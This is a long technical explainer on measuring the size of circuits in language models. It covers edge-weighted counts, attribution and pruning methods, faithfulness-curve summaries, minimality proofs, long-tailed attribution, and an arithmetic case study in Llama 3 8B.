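A list of edges shows which components communicate, unlike a list of components, and it can leave out the many connections that a component has but doesn't use for the behavior. The edges rarely form a chain from one layer to the next. In the copying circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found, 62% of the edges in the smallest Pythia model and 89% in the 410-million-parameter one skipped at least one layer.

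A single edge can still carry a lot of information. In GPT-2 small, an edge from a head carries the head's 64 numbers at every token, and an edge from an MLP carries the combined output of all the MLP's neurons.

Edge counts also grow much faster than component counts, because n components can have up to about n²/2 connections. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons for the agreement task, which gave up to 500,000 possible edges per prompt. Their best method needed roughly 100,000 edges to pass 80% faithfulness. On the same task and model, a circuit of about 200 neurons was more faithful than this edge circuit.

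Individual weights are the finest unit, so they can't contain smaller components. But a single weight rarely means anything on its own, and a list of a million weights doesn't show how they work together. Some researchers therefore split the weights into larger pieces. Linsefors notes that one such method found fewer active pieces in the MLPs than there are neurons.

### The weighted edge count

Mueller and colleagues needed to compare circuits made of different units in their benchmark, so they converted everything into edges. Including a component counts as including all its outgoing edges. Including only some of its output coordinates counts as the same fraction of those edges. The weighted edge count is

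|C| = Σ (coordinates of u in the circuit / all coordinates of u)

where the sum runs over every edge in the circuit and u is the component the edge leaves. Dividing by the number of edges in the whole model gives a percentage.

In GPT-2 small, a head in the sixth layer feeds the MLP in its own layer, the final output, and the six later layers. Each later layer has 37 inputs, three for each of its 12 heads and one for its MLP. The head therefore has 1 + 1 + 6 × 37 = 224 outgoing edges. The sixth layer's MLP has one fewer, 223, because it doesn't feed itself. If a circuit includes 100 of that MLP's 768 output coordinates, they count as 100/768 × 223, or about 29 edges.

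| Included in the circuit | Weighted edges | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| One head in the first layer | 409 | 1.26% |
| One head in the sixth layer | 224 | 0.69% |
| The sixth layer's whole MLP | 223 | 0.69% |
| 100 output coordinates of that MLP | 29 | 0.09% |
| One head in the last layer | 2 | 0.006% |

The conversion makes comparisons possible, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) used it to score eight methods from three teams in an open competition. But it produces odd counts. A head in the first layer counts about 200 times as much as a head in the last, although the two are the same size and may be equally hard to understand. A whole MLP counts slightly less than a head in the same layer, although it contains 3,072 neurons.

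The rates also favor circuits made of edges. The benchmark's smallest circuits are limited to 0.1% of the model, which is 32 edges in GPT-2 small, and every head or MLP before the last layer counts as more than that. On the indirect object task, attribution patching (a fast way to estimate the effect of an ablation) scored 0.03 when it selected edges and 0.38 when it selected whole components. A score of 0 is a perfect match with the model, and random circuits score 0.75. Mueller and colleagues attribute the poor scores of whole-component circuits largely to the number of edges each component counts as.

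There is no agreed way to apply the formula to hidden MLP neurons, the units that did best on the agreement task, because the benchmark's "neurons" are output coordinates. A natural extension would be to divide by the 3,072 neurons in a layer, so that 100 neurons in the sixth layer would count as about 7 edges. The same rule would work badly for learned features, because each feature would count half as much if the dictionary were twice as large.

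## Ranking components and drawing the faithfulness curve

To draw the faithfulness curve, a researcher scores every component on a set of training prompts, sorts the components by score, then keeps the top k and ablates the rest, for values of k up to the whole model. The researcher should measure faithfulness at each k on different prompts, because a ranking can overfit the prompts used for scoring. In the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues provide separate prompts for finding circuits, tuning the method and testing, and they keep one test set private. For the indirect object task, the private prompts use names and objects that appear in neither the training set nor the public test set.

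A single ranking gives nested circuits, so the top 20 components always include the top 10. The curve therefore takes little compute to draw, but the best possible set of 20 may not contain the best possible set of 10.

### Ways of scoring components

The most direct way to score a component is to patch it alone and record how much the behavior's score changes. This takes one model run per component for every prompt. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues found in *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) that scoring the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B this way took 97 minutes on the slowest of five tasks. Scoring the model's 1.6 million edges would take about 1,500 times as many runs.

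Conmy and colleagues' ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) prunes a model's edges without ranking them first. It starts with every edge in place and works backward from the output, removing one edge at a time. It restores an edge unless removing it raises the KL divergence from the intact model by less than a threshold τ. Earlier removals stay in effect during each test, so ACDC detects some interactions that separate patching misses. A larger τ gives a smaller circuit, so researchers can trace a curve by trying several values.

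Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on GPT-2 small with prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model completes with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had found. But the method failed at some settings on other tasks, and in one case the result depended on the order in which it tested the edges. ACDC is also slow; Khadka counted between about 3,400 and 19,900 forward passes per behavior in GPT-2 small.

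Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of patching every edge at once. The score for the edge from component i to component j is

(aᵢ − ãᵢ) · ∂z/∂hⱼ

Here aᵢ is component i's output on the original prompt, ãᵢ is its output on the counterfactual, hⱼ is the input to component j, and z is the behavior's score. The first factor is the change that patching would make, and the second is how fast the score responds to it. One forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass give these values for all edges.

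The estimate is exact only if the score responds at a constant rate, which it often doesn't. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example based on attention, which multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. If the input is x = 3 and the quantities are 4x and 5x, their product is 12 × 15 = 180. Replacing x with 0 lowers the product by 180. But the gradient at x = 3 is 120, so the estimate is 3 × 120 = 360, twice the true change.

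EAP-IG, the integrated-gradients version, averages the gradient over several points between the counterfactual and the original. With five evenly spaced points from x = 0.6 to x = 3, the average gradient is 72 and the estimate is 216. More points bring the estimate closer to 180. Mueller and colleagues used five steps, which multiplies the compute by about five. A variant that interpolates each layer's activations separately multiplies the compute again by the number of layers.

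Changing the rules of the backward pass can also improve the estimate. RelP, which produced the small neuron circuits for subject–verb agreement, does this, as does GIM, which Edin and colleagues propose. GIM halves the gradient where the model multiplies two quantities, which gives exactly 180 in the example. It also treats the model's normalization factors as constants and flattens the attention weights before computing their gradients, because gradients can otherwise understate the importance of tokens that carry the same information.

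Learned masks give each component a number between 0 (ablated) and 1 (intact). Training adjusts all the numbers together to preserve the behavior, while a penalty pushes them toward 0. Because many components are partly ablated at once, the mask can reflect their joint effects. But each penalty strength gives roughly one circuit size, so drawing a whole curve takes many training runs.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, remove the penalty and learn a ranking for all sizes in a single run. Each component i has a score sᵢ. At every training step the method draws a random budget k and gives each component the mask value

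αᵢ = σ(sᵢ + cₖ), with Σ αᵢ = k

where σ is the function that squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and cₖ is the shift that makes the values add up to k. The method then blends each component's normal activity with its counterfactual activity in the proportion αᵢ, and updates the scores to favor the original answer. The shift is the same for every component, so it never changes their order, and the finished scores give a circuit of any size. Training conventional masks at enough penalty strengths to cover the same sizes cost about 50 times as much.

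### Curves that rise above 1

The shape of the curve depends on where the ranking puts components that oppose the right answer, because a circuit without them can outscore the intact model. Suppose three heads contribute 4, −2 and 1 to the logit difference, their effects are additive, and full ablation gives a score of 0. The intact model then scores 3. Sorting the heads by signed score puts the opposing head last, and the circuits of one, two and three heads have faithfulness 1.33, 1.67 and 1. Sorting by absolute size puts the opposing head second and gives 1.33, 0.67 and 1.

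Ranking components by signed score suits a search for those that support the behavior. An explanation of the model's actual output must also include components that oppose the behavior, so absolute scores suit it better. Edin and colleagues follow the benchmark in using signed scores for one summary of the curve and absolute scores for another, so the two numbers they report for a single method can come from different circuits.

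### Three summaries of a curve

Let f(k) be the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share k of the model. The two areas that Mueller and colleagues use as measures are the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit–model distance (CMD):

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

In practice, the curve consists of straight lines between the points for the benchmark's ten sizes. A higher CPR is better, and the best CMD is 0.

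Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose the circuit recognition score (CRS), which gives small circuits more weight:

CRS = Σ wⱼ min(1, f(kⱼ)) / Σ wⱼ

The weight wⱼ is the spacing between neighboring sizes on a logarithmic scale. Because of the cap at 1, overshooting is neither rewarded nor penalized.

These two invented methods show how much the choice of summary matters:

| Share of the model kept | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
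|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Method B | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1 |

Method A has a CPR of 0.88 and a CMD of 0.12. Method B does better on both, with a CPR of 1.00 and a CMD of 0.09, because nearly all of the area lies between 10% and 100%, where its curve is higher and closer to 1. The sizes are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so the CRS is the average of the five capped values, and method A scores higher, 0.68 to 0.44. If method B reached 1.4 at 10% instead of 1.1, its CPR would rise to 1.15, but its CMD would worsen to 0.24 and its CRS would stay at 0.44, so it would beat method A only on CPR.

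Vaidyanathan and colleagues show the same reversal with two curves for subject–verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. The curve that stays at zero until about 1% of the components are included and then overshoots scores better on CPR and CMD, while the curve that rises early scores better on CRS.

Across the benchmark's ten circuit sizes, circuits with at most 1% of the model account for less than 1% of the area used to compute CPR and CMD, but about 39% of the weight in CRS. Arora and colleagues point out that even a random ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25, because its curve rises to 1 between half of the model and all of it. CRS is the most relevant of the three for finding how few components are enough. However, it reduces a curve to one number that depends on the smallest size tested, so it can't replace the circuit size at a stated faithfulness.

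### Benchmark results

The MIB benchmark covers four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Besides the indirect object task, it includes two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colors, and grade-school science questions. These are some of the CMD scores that Mueller and colleagues report for circuits made of edges:

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | Harder science questions, Llama 3.1 8B |
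|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Patching each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |

The dashes mark cases where the method needed too much compute to run. EAP-IG did best on average, though every method scored poorly on the harder science questions. Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because its long running time limited them to fewer prompts. An exact score for one edge may also not predict the effect of removing many edges at once.

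The 2025 BlackboxNLP shared task brought modest gains. One team averaged the scores from three gradient methods with those from a learned mask. Arad and colleagues report that this gave a CPR of 2.43 on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG, while the CMD was 0.03 for both. Another team discarded edges whose scores changed sign when it resampled the training prompts, and chose among the rest with integer programming. Its CMD was within 0.01 of EAP-IG's in eight of the nine results columns it entered, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG.

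CPR scores have risen much faster since then. GIM averaged 2.13 across the benchmark, against 1.56 for EAP-IG, although the two were about equal on CMD. Matryoshka attribution then took first place on the official leaderboard with an average of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. A CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits, averaged over all sizes, recover more than five times the logit difference they are supposed to explain. Matryoshka attribution's training objective encourages this because it maximizes the logit difference instead of matching the model's.

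Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested circuits of whole heads and MLPs released with *Matryoshka Attribution*. These circuits had an average CMD of about 0.92, worse than the 0.68–0.75 of Mueller and colleagues' random circuits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' own method, JuntaLearner, searches for sets of components whose ablation does the most damage to the behavior, and its average CMD was about 0.24. But the Matryoshka curves rose earlier on average and had a higher CRS for faithfulness than JuntaLearner's.

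Arora and colleagues acknowledge the problems with CPR. They also report how often a circuit ranks the right answer above the counterfactual one, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. On this measure, their method either beat integrated gradients or fell slightly behind, depending on the unit. It moved ahead when training sampled small budgets more often. The large CPR gap on the leaderboard is therefore poor evidence that circuits have become several times smaller.

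### Why a measured circuit size is an upper bound

If a circuit of 211 edges passes the faithfulness test, the smallest passing circuit has at most 211 edges and may have far fewer. Khadka ran three searches over the same edges of GPT-2 small, with a faithfulness measure based on KL divergence and a target of about 0.9. One search used a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to prune circuits for many behaviors.

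| Behavior | ACDC | EAP-IG | Learned pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 211 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Later year | 84 | 100 | 464 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 163 | 700 | 440 |
| Python documentation | 502 | 2,000 | 725 |

A researcher who had only the EAP-IG results would put the number of edges the indirect object task needs at nearly five times ACDC's count. The ratio between two behaviors also depends on the method. Agreement takes seven times as many edges as the later-year task with EAP-IG, but only about twice as many with ACDC.

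ACDC found the smallest circuits for nine of the ten behaviors that Khadka compared. For the tenth, naming a country's capital, ACDC's circuits had a faithfulness of at most 0.72 at any threshold, while learned pruning found a circuit with 650 edges and a faithfulness of 0.89.

Showing that no smaller circuit exists is much harder than finding a small one, because it means ruling out every smaller set. The 13-head version of the indirect object circuit is one of about 10¹⁸ possible sets of 13 heads in GPT-2 small. At a million tests per second, checking them all would take more than 30,000 years.

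### Kinds of minimality

Researchers often call a circuit minimal when they have proved something weaker than that it is the smallest. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four meanings with a toy network. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1, and six components:

- v₁ outputs x₂.
- v₂ and v₃ both output x₁.
- v₄ and v₅ both output x₁ ⊕ x₂.
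- v₆ always outputs 0.

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1. The network combines all six outputs with ⊕. Equal values cancel, so the result is always x₂. A circuit is faithful if it also gives x₂ on every input.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
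| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit anywhere in the network is smaller | v₁ |

The locally minimal circuit is three times as large as it needs to be. Removing v₂ or v₃ alone breaks it, but removing both leaves v₁, which is faithful on its own. The subset-minimal circuit contains no smaller faithful circuit, but a smaller one exists elsewhere in the network.

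Stronger guarantees of minimality take more tests. For a model with n components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about log₂ n tests, or about 15 for GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges. Repeatedly trying to remove each remaining component produces a locally minimal circuit in at most about n² tests, or about a billion for the same edges.

A single pass through the components is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. Opposing components can violate this condition. In the earlier example with three heads, suppose a circuit counts as faithful if its faithfulness is between 0.6 and 1.4. The head that adds 4 is faithful on its own, at 1.33. Including the head that adds 1 raises this to 1.67, which is too high, but the complete model is faithful again.

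The criteria that Wang and colleagues used for the indirect object circuit don't determine how many components are needed either. Niels and Iván show in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* that a circuit can be faithful, complete and minimal by those criteria even when a smaller circuit also meets all three.

### What researchers can prove about the smallest circuit

No search method is likely to find the smallest circuit efficiently in every network. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study questions such as whether a network has a circuit of at most u neurons that reproduces its output on a given input. They prove that many versions are NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Restricting the question to shallow networks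 doesn't remove the difficulty. For many versions, they also rule out efficient algorithms that guarantee a circuit whose size is within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within any percentage the user chooses.

These proofs cover the worst case for multilayer perceptrons, which are also part of every transformer. A trained network may have structure that makes its smallest circuit easier to find. Some weaker goals are also feasible, such as quasi-minimality, which Adolfi and colleagues introduced partly because it allows efficient algorithms.

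For small networks, Hadad and colleagues can certify a circuit's faithfulness over a continuous range of inputs instead of a sample. They join the network and the circuit into one network with a shared input. They then use a verification program to try to prove that the two outputs stay within a set tolerance of each other throughout a small region around each test image. A similar construction covers a continuous range of ablation values.

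They applied this to small image classifiers, including ones for handwritten digits and traffic signs, and counted neurons or convolutional filters. The circuits certified for ranges of inputs averaged between 7 and 30 components, and each took between 3 and 50 minutes to find. A search that tested only sample inputs took less than a second and gave slightly smaller circuits, but only 10–47% of those stayed faithful throughout the range.

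The same work shows how to prove lower bounds on circuit size when faithfulness is monotonic. A blocking set is a group of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. If a network has the blocking sets {a}, {b, c} and {c, d}, a faithful circuit needs at least two components, and {a, c} is the smallest candidate. If {a, c} passes the faithfulness test, no faithful circuit is smaller.

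Hadad and colleagues searched for blocking sets of up to three components. In some runs, an ordinary one-pass search found a circuit whose size equaled the lower bound, which proved that no smaller circuit existed. Verification programs cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models, so this method does not provide lower bounds for the language model circuits in the benchmark.

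## Why the last few percent of faithfulness cost so many components

Faithfulness curves usually climb steeply and then flatten. Hanna and colleagues found circuits for ten language tasks in five models, and report that faithfulness rises quickly toward 1 at first but reaches it only after many less important edges are added. In one version of GPT-2 small, raising faithfulness from 85% to 95% took sixteen times as many edges.

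### Long tails in attribution scores

Attribution scores often have the same shape as the curve, with a few large values and very many small ones. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, scored the features of a sparse autoencoder on the indirect object task. The autoencoder read the residual stream two-thirds of the way through GPT-2 small, and 1,612 of its 12,288 features were active at the relevant tokens. Elimadi ranked these features by absolute score and measured the top features' share of the total, called the attribution mass.

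| Features by rank | Share of attribution mass | Average share per feature |
|---|---|---|
| First 48 | 50% | 1.04% |
| Next 295 | 40% | 0.14% |
| Last 1,269 | 10% | 0.008% |

A feature in the first group has about 130 times the score of one in the last, on average.

For some behaviors, attribution is even less concentrated. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) examined how a model chooses between short-term and long-term options. The highest-scoring components each held at most a fraction of a percent of the attribution mass. The scores fit neither a power law nor an exponential and had no gap or elbow, so there was little reason to cut the ranking at any particular point.

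Attribution mass is also a poor substitute for faithfulness. It counts opposing features as if they helped, and the 343 features that hold 90% of the mass may not reproduce 90% of the behavior. Hanna and colleagues note that fast attribution methods rank edges more reliably than they estimate the size of each edge's effect.

### The same task in two versions of GPT-2 small

Elimadi also measured the curve in two models, both trained from the same GPT-2 small checkpoint on the same billion tokens of web text. The standard model only had to predict the next token. The adversarial model also had to predict well when an attack made small changes to its token embeddings to raise its loss. Both models still gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on more than 99% of prompts.

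For each model, Elimadi ranked all 32,491 edges by absolute EAP-IG score on 200 prompts. The ablated edges took their values from prompts with the two names swapped.

| Edges kept | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,491 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial model | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

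The standard model first reached 85% faithfulness at 1,000 edges, 90% at 4,000 and 95% at 16,000, which is about half of all its edges. The adversarial model reached the same levels at 1,000, 1,000 and 2,000 edges. The number of edges needed for the last few percent therefore depends on more than the task and the architecture, since the two models share both and perform almost equally well.

The direction of this result looks fairly reliable. Elimadi trained six adversarial models with different attack settings, and all of them reached 90% faithfulness with 1,000 or 2,000 edges and 95% with 2,000. In a second pair of models, trained on different web text, the standard model needed 4,000 edges for 90% and 8,000 for 95%, while the adversarial model needed 1,000 and 2,000.

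The size of the advantage is less certain. The adversarial model reached 97% faithfulness at 2,000 edges but fell back to 92% at 4,000, and it stayed above 95% only from 8,000 on. If every larger circuit in the ranking must also reach 95%, the advantage shrinks from eightfold to twofold. Elimadi also ran each measurement on a single set of prompts, so it is unclear how much the curves would change on another set.

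### What happens when one extrapolates the tail

Suppose a researcher has only the standard model's threshold counts and wants to know how many edges 99% would take. Let s be the shortfall, 1 − F, and assume that it follows a power law:

s(k) = c · k^(−p)

Raising faithfulness from 90% to 95% halves the shortfall but takes four times as many edges, 16,000 instead of 4,000. If the shortfall is inversely proportional to the number of edges raised to a power p, then 4^p = 2 and p = 0.5. At that rate, going from 95% to 99%, which divides the shortfall by five, would take 5² = 25 times as many edges, or 400,000. The power law can't hold up to 99%, because the model has only 32,491 edges and the shortfall is zero when all of them are included.

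Part of the problem is the coarse grid. Elimadi tested no sizes between 2,000 and 4,000 edges or between 8,000 and 16,000, so the standard model could have crossed 90% anywhere in the first range and 95% anywhere in the second. Depending on where it crossed, the same calculation gives anything from 40,000 to 2 million edges for 99%.

The threshold counts also omit the measured scores. At 16,000 edges the faithfulness was 0.98, well above the 95% threshold. Using the measured shortfalls of 0.10 at 4,000 edges and 0.02 at 16,000 gives a p of about 1.16 and lowers the estimate for 99% to about 29,000 edges. That estimate is at least possible, but it still rests on two data points.

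The full curve doesn't look like a power law. Between 1,000 and 8,000 edges, the shortfall drops only from 0.13 to 0.09, which corresponds to an exponent of p ≈ 0.18. Between 8,000 and 16,000, it drops from 0.09 to 0.02, or p ≈ 2.2. A formula fitted to a few thresholds can summarize a curve within the measured range, but I wouldn't trust it beyond that range, and measuring extra grid points takes relatively little compute.

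### Garden-path sentences

Feature circuits can have long tails too. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied garden-path sentences, which suggest one structure but turn out to have another. "The guitarist knew the song" can continue with a period, which makes the song the thing the guitarist knew, or with "was", which starts a new clause about the song. Similarly, "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma or "was". The score was the logit difference between the two continuations.

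| Model | Sentence type | Features in the circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | "knew the song" | 155 | 0.20 |
| Pythia-70M | "signed the bill" | 65 | 3.48 |
| Gemma 2 2B | "knew the song" | 179 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 2 2B | "signed the bill" | 182 | 0.23 |

Getting faithfulness close to 1 took many hundreds of features in Pythia and thousands in Gemma, too many to label by hand. The true counts are even higher, because Hanna and Mueller left all the features in the earliest layers running without counting them.

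The faithfulness score of 3.48 means the circuit's preference was more than three times as strong as the model's. Hanna and Mueller think the circuit probably lacked many features that push the other way. As they lowered the cutoff and let in more features, faithfulness slowly approached 1, though not steadily. Their formula may also have inflated the score, because it divides before averaging.

Incomplete circuits like these can still contain features that control the behavior. In Pythia, Hanna and Mueller turned the features for subjects, objects and clause boundaries up or down, and the model's preferred reading reversed for both sentence types. Doing the same to random features had no such effect.

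### What the tail might consist of

There are at least four explanations for a long tail, and several could be true of the same curve.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Many small contributions | Each batch of low-ranked edges helps a little, including on new prompts | Compare the next batch in the ranking with random batches of the same size |
| Estimation noise | Some important edges have low scores by mistake | Rank again with other prompts, more prompts or a better method |
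| Cancellation | Supporting and opposing edges nearly balance | Add the supporting and opposing edges separately |
| General upkeep | Low-ranked components mainly keep activations in the range that later layers expect | Ablate with the constants that do the least damage |

If a behavior consists of many narrow rules, the tail is part of the explanation and a better method won't remove it. Bayat Makou and colleagues used a control that could help test this. They compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random edge sets of the same size, and every circuit beat all of its random sets. We learn little about the tail from this result, because the highest-ranked edges could account for the whole difference. A more direct test would start from Elimadi's 1,000-edge circuit and add either the next 3,000 edges in the ranking or 3,000 random edges from the 31,491 outside the circuit. If both additions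 help equally, the ranking contains no useful information at that depth.

Good evidence suggests that rankings are noisy. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) patched edges in GPT-2 small one at a time and found that an edge's exact effect often varied across prompts by about half its average. With EAP, the variation was often larger than the average. This is manageable for an edge near the top of the ranking. If the variation equals the average, 200 prompts are enough to estimate the average to within about 7%.

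A tail edge is much harder to measure. If its average effect is 0.001 and the standard deviation across prompts is 0.02, the standard error with 200 prompts is 0.02 / √200 ≈ 0.0014, which is larger than the effect. Reducing the standard error to half the effect would take 1,600 prompts.

Noise of this kind lengthens the tail because it pushes useful edges deep into the ranking, so the circuit has to include thousands of others to reach them. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) shows how much the search method can matter for a circuit that refuses requests. Taking the top edges from a single ranking gave a faithfulness of 74% at 8,199 edges and 71% at 10,699. A connected circuit from the same search reached 86.5%, but with 21,605 edges. Searching the layers before and after layer 15 separately gave 85.6% with 10,699 edges, so about half of the larger circuit was unnecessary for that level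 of faithfulness.

Filtering out unstable edges doesn't always make a circuit more faithful. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, found that 9.1% of nonzero edge scores on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small changed sign across ten resamples of the prompts. Removing unstable edges raised the area under the faithfulness curve in all six combinations of model and task on their validation data, but in four of the six it also moved the curve further from 1. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, that distance rose from 0.04 to 0.10. Some of the discarded edges may really have worked against the right answer.

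Edges in the tail can have opposing effects that cancel, which makes the tail seem less important than it is. Suppose a circuit's main edges give a faithfulness of 0.9. Of the remaining edges, 500 each add 0.002 and 450 each subtract 0.002, for a net gain of 0.1. Matching the model's computation takes all 950, but adding just 50 of the edges that raise the score would also bring it to exactly 1. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that the circuit includes everything that matters.

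Real circuits do contain edges that work strongly against the behavior. When Nikankin and colleagues ranked edges by signed score, the area under the curve for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small was about 2.5, so the edges added last must lower the score a lot. Elimadi ranked edges by absolute score instead, and the standard model's circuits with up to 64 edges scored below full ablation, probably because strong opposing edges were added early.

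*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) supports the general upkeep explanation. The method replaces each component's output with a constant trained to minimize the damage from ablation. Any constant removes the same prompt-specific information, so if another constant does more damage, the extra damage comes from the value chosen. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the measured importance of the median head or MLP under optimal ablation was 33% of its importance under mean ablation and 11% of its importance under zero ablation.

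Li and Janson then searched for the best circuits under each kind of ablation. At 1,000 edges, the KL divergence from the intact model was 88% lower with trained constants than with values from random prompts of the task, 62% lower than with averages, and 32% lower than with counterfactual prompts. Much of the tail under the cruder ablations therefore seems to be an artifact. However, the constants may themselves help the circuit match the model, since they are fitted to the task and, like averages, could supply whatever is the same on every prompt.

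In Elimadi's standard model, the 7,000 edges after the first 1,000 add four percentage points, and the next 8,000 add seven. I find this hard to reconcile with thousands of edges each making a small, steady contribution. A few important edges ranked too low, or edges whose effects are offset only when opposing edges are added, would explain the late jump more naturally. Repeatedly splitting the last 8,000 edges in half would show where the jump occurs, and one could then check whether it also appears on new prompts.

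### Whether to stop at 80 or 85%

Hanna and colleagues took the smallest circuit in the ranking that reached 85% faithfulness, to leave out the long tail of edges. They wanted to compare which parts of a model different tasks use, and 85% seems reasonable for that. Thousands of edges with doubtful scores would have made the comparisons harder to interpret. Average circuit size ranged from 0.71% of a model's edges for subject–verb agreement to 3.00% for questions about the colors of objects.

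The threshold matters much more when circuit size is the result being reported. At 70% faithfulness, Elimadi's standard model had the smaller circuit, with 512 edges compared with 1,000 for the adversarial model. The two models tied at 80% and 85%, and the adversarial model had the smaller circuit at 90% and 95%. A paper that reported only one of these levels could have concluded that the standard model's circuit was smaller, larger, or the same size.

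The logit difference needed to meet a faithfulness threshold also depends on the ablation, which sets the zero point of the formula. If swapping the two names, as Elimadi did, turns a logit difference of 4 into −4, then 85% faithfulness means a logit difference of −4 + 0.85 × 8 = 2.8, which is only 70% of the intact model's.

I think a faithfulness threshold of 80 or 85% is defensible for finding the main components of a behavior, provided the researcher fixes it in advance. It isn't enough to show that the rest of the model doesn't matter. The omitted components may include strong ones that cancel each other out, and an average score doesn't show how the circuit would hold up if someone searched for the most damaging ablation outside it. At 95% or 99%, the list of components takes more bits to write down, and more of its entries may be there by accident.

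Researchers can also use stability to decide when to stop adding edges. Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts 100 times and compared the resulting circuits. On average, two circuits shared 56% of the edges that appeared in either one. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 80% overlap as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. A researcher could apply that test at each size on the curve and treat edges beyond the last stable size as unidentified, even if adding them improves the faithfulness score.

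## A full measurement: arithmetic in Llama 3 8B

In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues carried out most steps of the measurement on arithmetic, in the study that introduced the "bag of heuristics." They ran their main experiments on Llama 3 8B and found similar results in three other models.

### Prompts and scores

Each prompt is an arithmetic problem such as "226 − 68 =", with two numbers from 0 to 300. The operators are addition, subtraction, multiplication and whole-number division. The researchers left out prompts whose answer is negative or takes more than one token. For each operator, they used 100 prompts to find the circuit and 100 to test it, all of which the model answers correctly.

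To find the circuit, they patched in the activity of one head or MLP at a time from a random prompt such as "21 + 17 =". They scored each component by

E = ½ [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ]

where r is the right answer, r′ is the answer to the other prompt, and P and P\* are the probabilities before and after patching. If patching lowers the right answer from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises the other from 0.01 to 0.03, the score is ½ (2 + 0.5) = 1.25. Most of that comes from the unlikely answer, although its probability rose by only two percentage points.

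To test the circuit, they replaced everything outside it with averages over arithmetic prompts of all four kinds. The score was the right answer's logit divided by the largest logit, which is 1 whenever the model is right. The score can also be high when the model is wrong. For example, if the right answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong answer has the largest logit, 20, the score is 0.95.

### From heads to neurons

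With all the MLPs running, six attention heads are enough for a faithfulness of 0.96–0.98 on addition, subtraction and division. Multiplication takes 20 heads to reach 0.90. A circuit combining the heads for all four operators uses 22 of the model's 1,024 heads and has an average faithfulness of 0.96.

Three of these heads are in the circuit for every operator. One copies the first operand to the final token, one copies the operator, and one copies the second operand. A simple classifier trained on the model's activity can read the answer with high accuracy only at the final token, from layer 16 onward. Nikankin and colleagues therefore looked for the arithmetic in the MLPs of the last 16 layers.

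The researchers patched the neurons in those layers one at a time and kept those with the strongest effects. About 200 neurons per layer, or 3,200 per operator, were enough for high faithfulness. That is roughly 1.4% of the neurons in those layers, which the paper rounds to 1.5%.

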